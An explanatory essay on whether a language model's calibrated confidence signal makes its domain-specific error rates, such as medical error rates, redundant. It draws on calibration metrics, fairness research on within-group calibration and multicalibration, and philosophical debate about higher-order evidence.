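# Does a language model's calibrated confidence make its domain error rates irrelevant?

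## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions on almost every subject and get many of them wrong. Researchers therefore try to attach a confidence signal to each answer, a number between 0 and 1 that users can read as the probability that the answer is correct. Evaluators also measure a model's domain error rate, the share of questions in a subject, such as medicine, that it answers wrongly on some test set. How these two numbers are related is a question in probability. Philosophers have long debated a closely related question about what someone should believe after learning that their own judgment is unreliable.

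Suppose a user asks a model whether two drugs are safe to take together, and the model says yes, with a confidence signal of 0.9. The model then receives its domain error rate for medicine, which is 34% because it got 340 of 1,000 test questions wrong. Should its confidence in the answer drop below 0.9?

Error rates of that size are realistic. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) put 230 consumer questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen doses to eight models, which answered between 44.8% and 62.2% of them correctly. Average stated confidence was only modestly higher on the right answers than on the wrong ones. A model's error rate also depends heavily on what the test contains. In *RxSafeBench* (2025), a test built on simulated medical consultations, DeepSeek-R1 scored 59.27% on whether a patient's condition rules a drug out and 38.12% on drug interactions,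 so its "medical" error rate could be 41% or 62%. The prompt matters too. When Kousar and colleagues added a sheet of drug facts to it, the error rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra on the same dosing questions fell from 45.2% to 33.0%.

### Where a confidence signal comes from

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing from that distribution. The confidence signal that takes the least computation is the probability of the answer's own tokens. On a multiple-choice question the answer is a single letter, so one probability is enough. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that the largest models they studied gave well-calibrated probabilities on a wide range of such questions, provided the options had visible letters. Free-form answers have several tokens. Kim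 and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that a long answer does not score low merely because of its length. For example, three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.76. But this number measures how likely the model is to write those particular words, so "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability between them even though they are the same answer.

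Kadavath and colleagues got around this by showing the model its own proposed answer and asking whether it was true or false. They used the probability the model gave to "True" as the signal and named it P(True). *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a typical version, in which the prompt contains the question and the model's full response, and the score is the probability of the token for the option "True".

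Another method is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the sampling, and count how often the most common answer appears. This needs no access to the model's internals, but agreement can be much higher than accuracy. On the dosing questions, GPT-5.6-terra gave its most common answer in 93.6% of runs and was right on 54.8% of questions. Kousar and colleagues found a gap of 25 to 40 percentage points between agreement and accuracy in all eight models.

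People with access to a model's internals can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether its answer is correct, without changing the model. The activations seem to hold this information before the model starts to answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations recorded after the question and before the first token. In open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, these probes predicted success better than the models' own stated forecasts.

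Finally, one can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. There is some evidence that this percentage is more than a figure made up on request. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, altered the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B at chosen positions and observed the effect on its confidence ratings. Information about confidence collected at the position just after the answer, before the model had reached the request for a rating, and flowed from there into the rating. This information also accounted for variation in the ratings that token probabilities did not explain.

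These methods can give very different numbers for the same answer. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence, probes and sampling agreement in five small Qwen2.5 models. The rank correlation between raw stated confidence and the probe was 0.086, close to none (though their probe predicted whether repeated answers would differ, a slightly different target from correctness). Asked 15,000 times to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or above 13,121 times. They were then given the same questions with an option to pass, scored +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. They passed on 26.8% of the questions they had rated 90 or above. Passing makes sense under that rule only when the chance of being right is below two thirds, so the ratings and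 the passes cannot both reflect good estimates of that chance.

Token probabilities are no more stable. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five models and four datasets, the average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) suggests a possible reason for such splits. Inside the models it studied, the direction that best predicts accuracy is almost at right angles to the direction that best predicts stated confidence, so a model's internal state can change along one without changing along the other. No method of estimating confidence is clearly best, either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), sampling agreement tracked correctness best on 50 hard science questions,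 while stated confidence was better for deciding which answers to withhold. With so few questions, both differences were within the noise.

So "confidence 0.9" is an incomplete description until one knows which method, model and prompt produced it.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A signal is calibrated if, among the answers that get confidence s, a fraction s are correct:

P(correct given signal = s) = s, for every value s the signal takes.

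Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, illustrate calibration with a weather forecaster. On days when a calibrated forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin.

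Discrimination is a separate property from calibration. It is how well the confidence signal separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the signal's absolute level. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains the AUROC as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. The AUROC is how often that bet wins, counting a tie as half a win, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

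The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer at confidence 0.9 contributes 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

A made-up example shows how the three measures can differ. A model answers 1,000 questions on many subjects and gets 700 right. It gets 540 of the 600 questions in one group right and 160 of the 400 in the other. The same answers could come with any of three different signals.

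| Signal | Calibration error | Discrimination (AUROC) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on the 600, 0.4 on the 400 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.150 |
| 0.7 on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| 0.99 on the 600, 0.7 on the 400 | 0.174 | 0.79 | 0.191 |

The constant signal of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. The signal in the last row is badly overconfident, yet it ranks the answers exactly as well as the one in the top row, because discrimination depends only on the order in which a signal puts the answers. It also has a better Brier score than the constant 0.7.

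Real signals show the same pattern. Ghosh and colleagues had all three signals for 842 questions. On these, stated confidence (after recalibration) had about half the calibration error of sampling agreement (0.033 against 0.068) but a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Its calibration error was low because it stayed near the average accuracy, much like the constant signal in the table.

An off-the-shelf model can do poorly on both calibration and discrimination. In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) measured the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on MetaMedQA, a set of clinical questions, and found a calibration error of 0.23 and an AUROC of 0.71. After they trained the model on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia questions to report better confidence, it had a calibration error of 0.18 and an AUROC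 of 0.75.

Calibration is defined by averages over a whole population of questions, so a signal can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated on some part of that population, including medicine. This limit is important for the drug question.

### Evidence about the question and evidence about the judge

Philosophers distinguish first-order evidence, which bears on the question itself, from higher-order evidence, which bears on how reliably one judges such questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the standard illustration. Aisha, a pilot flying a small unpressurised plane, wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges, dials and maps together support one answer or the other to degree 0.99. She calculates that she has enough, which is what the evidence supports. Then she checks her altitude and sees that she is at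 serious risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs a person's reasoning while leaving them feeling clear-headed. Pilots who do this sort of calculation at this altitude get the right answer only half the time.

The altitude doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank, so it is hard to see how it could count against Aisha's conclusion. Yet flying out over the Pacific at 99% confidence looks reckless. Philosophers disagree about which consideration should take priority, and some hold that Aisha should stay confident about the fuel while doubting that she reasoned well.

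In the drug case, the wording of the question and whatever the model has encoded about the two compounds are first-order evidence. The 34% is higher-order evidence and contains no pharmacological information. Hypoxia leaves Aisha's sense of certainty intact, so that sense cannot warn her, but a model's confidence signal might warn of errors because it can drop on the questions where the model tends to fail. Researchers can check whether it does by comparing it with thousands of past answers. Some signals may pass that check, and others may be no more reliable than Aisha's sense of certainty.

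### Screening off, and three possible answers

The idea that the signal might already contain everything the error rate has to offer has a precise form. B screens off C from A when, once B is known, learning C does not change the probability of A:

P(A given B and C) = P(A given B).

Suppose A is that a neighbour woke at five this morning, B is that the alarm clock next door rang at five, and C is that someone set the alarm the night before. If we know only C, we have a reason to believe A. But if we already know B, C adds nothing, because setting the alarm could only have woken the neighbour by making it ring. This stops being true if there is a second route from C to A. Suppose the person next door sets an alarm only when catching an early train, and on those mornings also drags a suitcase down the stairs, which could wake the neighbour too. Then C is still evidence for A, even if we know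 B.

For the drug question, A is that the answer is correct, B is that the signal is 0.9, and C is that the question is medical and the model gets 34% of medical questions wrong. The signal screens off the error rate if medical answers with a signal of 0.9 are correct as often as all answers with that signal. This depends on calibration within the domain, meaning whether the signal is calibrated on medical questions alone.

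There are three ways to treat the 34%. One is to ignore it and leave the confidence at 0.9, on the view that the signal already accounts for it. Another is to replace the confidence with the accuracy it implies, which puts this answer, and every other medical answer the model gives, at 0.66. The third is to combine the two into a new number, most naturally between 0.66 and 0.9, which requires a rule for how much each should count. Aisha can likewise stay at 0.99, drop to 0.5, or settle on a number in between.

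## Why calibration must hold inside each domain

The 34% is redundant only if medical answers given with 0.9 confidence are right 90% of the time. Calibration over all questions doesn't guarantee this.

### The condition

Let Y be 1 when an answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong. Let S be the confidence signal and D the domain of the question. In these symbols, the signal screens off the domain if

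P(Y = 1 given S = s and D = d) = P(Y = 1 given S = s), for every s and d.

If the signal is calibrated, the right-hand side is just s, so this becomes

P(Y = 1 given S = s and D = d) = s, for every s and d.

If a model's confidence is calibrated and the domain adds no information about correctness once the confidence is known, the confidence must be calibrated within every domain. The converse also holds. If answers at 0.9 are right 90% of the time in every domain, they are right 90% of the time in any mixture of domains, so the confidence is calibrated overall and the domain adds nothing. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) describes calibration by group in the same way, as calibration combined with a lack of dependence on the group. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) limits the condition to combinations of group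 and score that actually occur. If no medical answer ever gets 0.9, the condition does not apply to medicine at that level.

Overall calibration is weaker because it fixes only an average. Let a(s, d) be the accuracy of answers in domain d at confidence s, and w(s, d) the share of all answers at confidence s that come from domain d. Then overall calibration requires only that

s = the sum over domains of w(s, d) × a(s, d).

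Good results in other domains can hide poor results in medicine, and they can hide more when medicine's share of the answers is smaller. If a model is calibrated overall and half of the answers it gives at 0.9 confidence are medical, at least 80% of those medical answers must be right, because the other half can't be more than 100% right. But if only one in ten is medical, the model could get every medical answer wrong and every other answer right, and still be perfectly calibrated at 0.9. Gopalan and Hu worry about a milder case, in which a predictor of disease risk could be calibrated over the general population but miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the overall calibration error much.

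0.9 is still a good number for a user who has nothing else to go on. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and going without one on a wet day has a loss of 0.9, so it makes sense to carry one whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. Anyone who sees only a calibrated forecast does best by treating it as the true chance. Two calibrated forecasters can give 60% and 30% for the same day, because each number is an average over a different set of days. Similarly, 0.9 can be the right figure for all answers at this confidence while 0.82 is the right figure for the medical ones. A user who knows that the question is medical should want the medical figure.

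### Two models with the same error rates

Two hypothetical models each answer 1,000 medical and 1,000 history questions. Both get 34% of the medical questions and 16% of the history questions wrong, and both give every answer a confidence of 0.9 or 0.6.

| Case | Domain | Answers at 0.9 | Correct | Answers at 0.6 | Correct | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Medicine | 200 | 180 (90%) | 800 | 480 (60%) | 34% |
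| A | History | 800 | 720 (90%) | 200 | 120 (60%) | 16% |
| B | Medicine | 500 | 410 (82%) | 500 | 250 (50%) | 34% |
| B | History | 500 | 490 (98%) | 500 | 350 (70%) | 16% |

In case A, medicine has a high error rate because the model is unsure on many medical questions, and the signal is low on those. The answer about the two drugs is one of the 200 medical answers at 0.9, and nine in ten of those are right. Most of the errors that make up the 34% error rate come from the other 800 answers. Lowering the 0.9 because of those errors would be a mistake, since the signal already separates this answer from the answers to harder questions.

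In case B, the signal doesn't reflect that medicine is harder than history. Half the answers in each domain get 0.9, but the ones in medicine are right only 82% of the time. Learning the question's domain should therefore change the confidence from 0.9 to 0.82 for medicine or 0.98 for history.

The pooled figures are the same for both models. Each has 1,000 answers at 0.9, of which 900 are right, and 1,000 at 0.6, of which 600 are right. So both are perfectly calibrated overall, and they have the same AUROC and the same Brier score. Their domain error rates match too. Someone who knows that a model is calibrated overall and gets 34% of medical questions wrong still can't tell whether 0.9 should stay where it is or drop to 0.82. (How far to move on a bare error rate, without the rest of the table, is a harder problem.)

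The two models differ in their mean confidence on medical questions. In case A it is 0.66, which equals the accuracy. In case B it is 0.75, which leaves a confidence gap of 0.09. A nonzero gap always means that the signal is miscalibrated within the domain.

But a gap of zero doesn't prove that the model is calibrated within a domain. Suppose that in case C the model gives the same number of answers at each confidence level as in case A, and gets 140 of the 200 medical answers right at 0.9 and 520 of the 800 at 0.6. In history it gets 760 of 800 right at 0.9 and 80 of 200 at 0.6. The error rates are still 34% and 16%, the model is still calibrated overall, and mean confidence equals accuracy in both domains. Yet a medical answer at 0.9 is right only 70% of the time. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) call a predictor "accurate in expectation" if its average prediction matches the average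 outcome, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They introduce calibration as a stronger requirement because such a predictor can still make distinctions that don't reflect real differences.

### The same condition in the study of fairness

The same condition appears in research on algorithmic fairness. Courts, banks and hospitals use scores to estimate, for example, the chance that a defendant will be arrested again, and critics ask whether a given score means the same thing for people of different groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, call this requirement calibration within groups. They also state it as independence, meaning that among people with the same score, the outcome doesn't depend on the group. If this fails, they point out, whoever uses the scores has an incentive to treat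 two people with the same score differently. Replacing people with answers and groups with domains gives the condition for ignoring the 34%.

The best-known dispute was over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for use in decisions such as bail. Journalists at ProPublica reported that it was more likely to overstate the risk of Black defendants and understate the risk of white defendants. Its developer replied that the scores were calibrated by race. Both claims can be true. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) explains that when the underlying risks differ between groups, even an algorithm that captures each person's risk accurately will have different error rates for each group. Case A is an example, with error rates of 34% and 16% in its two domains and a signal that means the same thing in both.

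Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an example with two cities. A forecaster gives a 0.8 chance of rain on each of ten days in city A and 0.2 on each of ten days in city B. It then rains on eight days in A and on two in B. Rain really was more likely in A, and nobody could have told the sunny days from the rainy ones beforehand, though the mayor of A may complain that her sunny days were given a higher chance of rain than B's equally sunny days.

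A theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues shows that this kind of complaint is almost unavoidable. If a score is calibrated within each group, it can also give positive cases the same average score in both groups, and negative cases the same average score in both groups, only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate. In the example of the two models, the groups are domains, the positive cases are correct answers, and the base rate is accuracy. In case A, the mean confidence of correct answers is 0.68 in medicine and 0.86 in history. In case B, the two means are 0.79 and 0.78. A confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a different accuracy in each domain in case B, yet a designer who compared only these means would think that case B treats the domains evenly and that case A is biased against medicine.

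The fairness literature often calls a score "sufficient" when, once you know the score, knowing the group doesn't help you predict the outcome. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) distinguish sufficiency from group calibration in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*. Suppose that in every domain, a model gives 0.95 confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time. The confidence is too high, but the domain adds no information, because anyone who has learned to read 0.95 as 0.8 can do so in every domain. Benger and Ligett note that this sort of relabelling can always make a sufficient score group-calibrated. Overconfidence is therefore a reason to consider the domain only when it varies by domain.

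Benger and Ligett also point out that a score can be perfectly calibrated in each group and stop being sufficient once someone converts it to a yes or no. Suppose an app puts a tick beside every answer with a confidence of at least 0.8, and that ticked answers are at either 0.8 or 0.96, with both levels calibrated in both domains. Three quarters of the ticked answers in medicine are at 0.8, compared with one quarter in history. A ticked answer is then right 84% of the time in medicine and 92% of the time in history. Users who see only the tick therefore have a reason to take the subject into account, which they wouldn't have if they saw the number.

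The same arithmetic can mislead researchers who test for domain effects. They usually sort answers into bins of similar confidence, and a bin that runs from 0.8 to 1.0 mixes confidence levels just as the tick does. Medicine will look worse than history inside that bin even if the signal is calibrated in both. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) prove that binning inflates estimates of this kind of difference, and they subtract a correction for it.

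### How much knowing the domain is worth

The Brier score gives a measure of what a user gains from learning the domain. Among answers at confidence s, someone who sees only a calibrated signal should forecast s, and the expected squared error of that forecast is s(1 − s). Someone who also knows the domain should forecast a(s, d), with an expected squared error of a(s, d) × (1 − a(s, d)). Average this second quantity over the domains and subtract it from the first. Because s is the average of the a(s, d), most of the terms cancel, and what remains is a variance:

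value of knowing the domain at confidence s = the sum over domains of w(s, d) × (a(s, d) − s)².

In case B, accuracy at 0.9 confidence is 0.82 in medicine and 0.98 in history. Each is 0.08 away from 0.9, so the mean squared difference is 0.08² = 0.0064. At 0.6, the two accuracies are each 0.10 away, so it is 0.01. Half the answers are at each level, so the average is 0.0082, and the Brier score falls from 0.165 to 0.157 when the user takes the domain into account. In case A, every difference is zero and the Brier score stays at 0.165. In case C, the mean squared difference is 0.01 at both levels, so the average is higher than in case B, even though the confidence gaps were zero.

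Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide the error of a probability forecast into a calibration loss, an irreducible loss due to chance, and a "grouping loss", which arises when a forecaster gives the same number to cases with different true probabilities. Under the Brier score, the grouping loss is the average variance of the true probability among cases with the same confidence. In their example, 60% of people with a calibrated cancer-risk score of 0.6 have cancer, but one subgroup could consist entirely of patients with cancer and another could have a rate of 20%. Dividing the cases into regions, such as domains, splits the grouping loss into variance between the regions and variance within them. Researchers can estimate the variance between regions from right and wrong answers alone, but not the variance within them, because nobody observes the true probability for a single case. When the regions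 are domains, the variance between them is the value of knowing the domain, which is therefore a lower bound on the grouping loss.

In case B, among answers given a confidence of 0.9, 18% of the medical answers are wrong but only 2% of the history answers are, a ninefold difference. A gain of 0.0082 makes this difference sound negligible, partly because squaring makes small differences smaller. If a pharmacy wanted to show customers only answers with at least an 85% chance of being right, and relied on the model's confidence, it would show these medical answers even though only 82% of them are right.

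Assuming for now that the user has the full table of results, they can also use the Brier score to compare the three responses to the 34%.

| Confidence used | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal alone (0.9 or 0.6) | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| The domain's accuracy alone (0.66 or 0.84) | 0.179 | 0.179 | 0.179 |
| The accuracy at that confidence in that domain | 0.165 | 0.157 | 0.155 |

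Replacing the signal with the domain's accuracy is the worst choice in all three cases, including the two where the signal is miscalibrated within domains. It gives every medical answer a confidence of 0.66 and loses the signal's ability to separate better answers from worse ones. If the signal is calibrated, replacing it is better only when the signal varies less from answer to answer than accuracy does from domain to domain.

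### A constant signal and an ideal one

A model that attaches 0.75 to all 2,000 answers is calibrated overall, because 1,500 of them are right. But the domain still moves a user's estimate to 0.66 or 0.84, and any other fact that distinguishes easier questions from harder ones would move it too. Knowing the domain is worth 0.0081 to this user, almost the same as the 0.0082 in case B. The signal in case B ranks answers much better than a constant does, but it contains none of the information that the domain provides.

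Liu and colleagues point to a different degenerate signal, which gives every member of a group the group's average accuracy. Here, every medical answer would get 0.66 and every history answer 0.84. This signal is calibrated within each domain, and it makes the domain redundant because the number already identifies it. But it can't distinguish one medical answer from another, so calibration within domains isn't enough to make a signal useful.

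A signal equal to the true probability that the answer is correct, given everything in the question, meets this condition for every fact that can be read from the question, such as its subject, its length or whether it mentions a drug. Among questions that share such a fact and have a signal of s, each answer has a probability s of being correct, so a fraction s of the answers will be correct. Liu and colleagues prove that the condition holds for a score that uses both the features and the group.

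A model's confidence may not allow for the difficulty of medicine even when a question is obviously medical, because the confidence does not contain everything the question does. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of risk scores illustrates this loss of information. Each person in their model has a feature vector containing all the data available about them, so once the vector is known, the group adds no information. Calibration within groups is still a separate requirement, because a score puts people with many different feature vectors into one bin, and the group can carry information about people in the same bin. A confidence of 0.9 is also a bin, which groups many different questions together. In case B, the model receives the full text of the medical questions, yet the signal is the same as for history.

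A drug regulator may change its advice after a model's training has ended. If nothing in the question reflects the change, even the ideal signal can't, so news of the change would still be a reason to revise the confidence. Many factual questions also have one fixed answer. If the model always gives the same reply to such a question, that reply is always right or always wrong, so its true probability of being right, given the whole question, is 1 or 0. A signal that matched this probability would distinguish right replies from wrong ones without error. Practical signals fall well short of that, so for them the condition has to be checked for each group.

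Liu and colleagues do offer a guarantee for signals that come close to the ideal. For squared error, the average gap between a score and the actual frequency in its group is at most four times the square root of the score's excess error, meaning its error above that of the best score using both features and group. They also found that ordinary training gave scores fairly close to calibrated across many groups, on income data and on records of pretrial defendants, even when the score didn't take the group as an input. This gives some reason to hope that a well-trained signal is roughly calibrated in most domains. But the bound is loose, since an excess error of 0.01 allows an average gap of up to 0.4, and they prove that the square root is unavoidable in the worst case. In Case B, a signal that is off by 0.08 or 0.10 in each domain has an excess error of only 0.0082, so a low overall error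 is weak evidence of calibration within each domain. The theorem applies to any score, but the bound is weak unless the excess error is small. Training a risk score on outcomes aims directly at a small error, whereas a language model's token probabilities come from training it to write text.

### Overlapping groups and narrower topics

The drug question is about medicine, pharmacology and interactions, and it is also a yes-or-no question. A user might have an error rate for any of these groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration to handle many groups at once. A predictor is α-calibrated on a group if, after setting aside at most a fraction α of the group's members, the average true probability among members with prediction v is within α of v. It is α-multicalibrated on a collection of groups, which may overlap, if it is α-calibrated on every group in the collection. If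 a signal is multicalibrated, with α close to zero, on a collection that contains medicine, pharmacology and yes-or-no questions, the error rate for each of these groups is close to redundant on its own.

Their method starts with any set of predictions and looks for a group and a confidence level at which the predictions are off. It shifts those predictions towards the observed frequency and repeats until it finds no more violations. In case B it would move medical answers from 0.9 to 0.82 and from 0.6 to 0.5, and history answers from 0.9 to 0.98 and from 0.6 to 0.7. Afterwards the domain adds no information about whether an answer is correct, because the corrected confidence already reflects it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the corrections reduce accuracy very little at worst, and improve it when they are large. The number of labelled examples required grows only logarithmically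 with the number of groups, but rises steeply as the smallest group shrinks.

Multicalibration covers only the groups in the collection, which leaves out their intersections unless somebody adds them. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of four kinds of question with 0.9 confidence. It is right on 80% of yes-or-no medical questions, 100% of open-ended medical questions, 100% of yes-or-no questions about other subjects and 80% of open-ended questions about other subjects. It is then right on 90% of medical questions and 90% of yes-or-no questions, so its confidence is calibrated at 0.9 on both groups. But the answer about the two drugs is both medical and yes-or-no, so its chance of being right is 80%.

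The same thing can happen with a topic inside a domain. In case A, 180 of the 200 medical answers at 0.9 are right. Suppose 50 of the 200 concern drug interactions, and the model gets 35 of those right and 145 of the other 150. The signal is calibrated within medicine, so the 34% is redundant, but only 70% of the drug interaction answers at 0.9 are right. A user who learns this should lower the 0.9 to about 0.7 for those answers, even though the model's record in medicine as a whole is no reason to lower it.

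Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, argue that a model can be overconfident on one kind of input and underconfident on another, and that these regions need not match dataset labels or any obvious human division. They built an artificial dataset with three clusters. The stated confidence was accurate in one cluster, and they shifted the true log-odds of the outcome down by 1 in another and up by 1 in the third. For an input at confidence 0.9, such a shift makes the true probability about 0.77 or 0.96. The errors largely cancelled, so a plot of accuracy against confidence over all the data looked nearly perfect. Their method estimates the local error by averaging over similar inputs. Without the cluster labels, its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true error.

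They had 10,000 examples and a known truth to compare against. Narrow topics in real use have far fewer examples, which soon makes the check much weaker. If a model got 7 of 10 interaction questions right at a confidence of 0.9, that would be weak evidence of a problem, because a perfectly calibrated model would do that badly or worse about 7% of the time.

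## What philosophers say about judgments, track records and double counting

Anyone with enough labelled answers can check by counting whether the 34% is redundant. Philosophers have argued over similar cases without counts, usually about one person who reaches a conclusion and then learns something that casts doubt on how she reached it. They disagree about whether she may still use her original evidence, how much her track record should change her confidence, and when she would be counting the same evidence twice.

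### Do judgments screen evidence?

Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, imagines someone who rationally judges from evidence E that p is true. Call the fact that she made this judgment J. Anyone else who knew her to be rational and well informed would treat J as a reason to believe p. She herself could count both E and J as evidence, but that looks like counting E twice, since she made the judgment only because of E. She could instead hold that J adds nothing once she has E, or that E adds nothing once she has J. Weatherson calls this last view "judgments screen evidence".

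He compares this with fingerprints, which add nothing to the case against a suspect once detectives know she was at the scene when the crime happened. If judgments screen evidence, the evidence E is like the fingerprints and the judgment J is like her presence at the scene.

Weatherson takes the principle seriously because several popular views seem to need it, even though it may seem perverse for someone to stop using evidence that is right in front of her. The philosopher David Christensen describes someone who solves a logic puzzle and then hears that she has taken a drug that impairs most people's logic. Christensen thinks she should become less confident in her answer. This is hard to explain, because her premises still entail the answer and the drug has nothing to do with the premises. It is easy to explain if her judgment is all the evidence she has left, since the drug is a reason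 to distrust her judgment.

Andy Egan and Adam Elga describe a driver who is wrong more often than right when he thinks through a close call at a junction. They conclude that he should have no opinion about which way to turn. Weatherson replies with a case in which nine experts recommend the same answer and a tenth person, who knows that he tends to be wrong, listens to them and agrees. His agreement is slight evidence against the answer, but the experts' testimony should outweigh it. It can't if making up his mind cancels that testimony, so Egan and Elga's conclusion seems to depend on the principle that a judgment cancels the evidence it is based on.

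Weatherson thinks the principle is false, partly because of a medical example. Helen is twelve hours into a shift, when doctors tend to be too cautious. She is immune to this but has no reason to think so. She concludes that a patient probably needs 100 micrograms of a drug, but that dose would do harm on some realistic explanations of the symptoms, which more tests would rule out. Weatherson argues that if Helen's judgment had replaced the medical evidence, she should prescribe the drug without testing because doctors in her position are overcautious, and that this would be terrible practice.

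A defender of the principle could fairly answer that the example concerns what Helen should do rather than what she should believe. Weatherson himself separates belief from action in discussing a doctor who has been awake for 36 hours. He thinks the doctor can keep their belief about the right dose but must still double-check it, because of the duty of care. Helen could likewise become a little more confident in the dose and still have a duty to the patient to run the tests.

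His regress argument is harder to answer. If J screens off E, the person's evidence is now J, and presumably she makes a new judgment on the basis of J. By the same principle the new judgment screens off J, a further one screens off that, and in the end she has no unscreened evidence at all. She could avoid this by making only judgments that are stable, meaning that learning she has made them gives her no reason to change them. Weatherson replies with a baseball fan who knows he is slightly overconfident. When the fan's credence (his degree of confidence) that a team will win is x, the credence he ought to have is

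y = x + sin(2πx)/50.

This moves a credence of 0.9 to about 0.888. The only credences it does not change are 0, ½ and 1, so a fan limited to stable credences would have to be either certain or undecided about every game, which is absurd when a strong team plays a weak one.

Weatherson sees no good reason to take the remaining option, which is to correct a judgment once for known biases and leave the correction itself uncorrected.

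A user of a model's confidence signal has a reason to correct it only once. Suppose the fan's curve describes the signal, so that answers at 0.9 are right 88.8% of the time. A user who reads 0.9 as 0.888 then has the right number. Putting 0.888 through the curve again would give 0.875, and further rounds would move it towards 0.5, but these rounds would be mistakes because the curve describes raw signals and 0.888 is already corrected. The correction may be slightly off if it is based on few answers, and new answers can reveal that. The fan is worse off than the user if his corrected credences are overconfident too.

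Even if Weatherson is right, his conclusion doesn't settle the drug question. He attacks the principle that a judgment makes first-order evidence redundant, so that a pilot's gauges, for instance, would stop mattering once she had drawn her conclusion. The drug question involves the much weaker claim that a confidence signal makes a track record redundant, and the first-order evidence could keep all its force. A pharmacist who reads the question can probably improve on a signal of 0.9, which leaves out most of what the question contains about the two drugs. But the signal might still account for everything a user would learn from the model's error rate in medicine.

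### People as thermometers

We treat someone as a thermometer when we use her beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, asks whether we should treat our own beliefs the same way. If we should, it seems that we can't reasonably trust our own convictions over someone else's without prior reason to think we are more reliable. White suggests, on probabilistic grounds, that this problem may not be as bad as it looks.

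The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a rule that White discusses, under which someone who concludes that p should have a credence in p equal to her prior expected reliability about p. Schoenfield (2015) calls the general view calibrationism in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*. This is a view about what it is rational to believe, whereas calibration is a property of a signal over many answers. Calibrationism explains a common reaction to the hypoxia case. People who think that a pilot with a 50% success rate should be 0.5 confident would probably also accept 0.55 for a rate of 55% and 0.6 for 60%.

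Taken literally, though, the rule is wrong even for real instruments. Schoenfield gives the formula for an instrument with two possible readings in a later paper, *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*. Suppose the instrument is right with probability r whichever answer is true, and the user's credence in p was c before she looked. If it reads "p", her credence should become

c × r / (c × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r)).

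This equals r when c is ½, but usually not otherwise. Suppose a model answers 66% of yes-or-no questions about drug pairs correctly, with the same accuracy on safe and unsafe pairs, and that 80% of the pairs people ask about are safe. When it calls a pair safe, it is right about 89% of the time. When it calls a pair unsafe, it is right about 33% of the time. A confidence of 0.66 would be too low for the first answer and too high for the second, though it is the correct average. The encyclopedia notes that estimates of reliability on a particular occasion must account for base rates for this kind of reason.

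Schoenfield's dilemma is about which proposition should receive the credence. Suppose a pilot judges that she has enough fuel, although her gauges in fact support the opposite conclusion, and then learns that people in her condition judge correctly 60% of the time. On one version of calibrationism, she should be 0.6 confident that she has enough, because that is what she judged. On the other, she should be 0.6 confident that she doesn't, because that is what her first-order evidence best supports.

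Schoenfield argues that calibrating to one's judgment makes it too easy to count as rational. Someone who misreads her evidence badly, but has independent reason to think herself reliable, can be highly confident in her mistake and still be rational. Schoenfield grants that one can resist the argument in some cases, but thinks too many cases remain. Calibrating to what the evidence supports avoids this result, but Schoenfield finds it puzzling and unmotivated, since it can raise the pilot's confidence in a conclusion she never drew.

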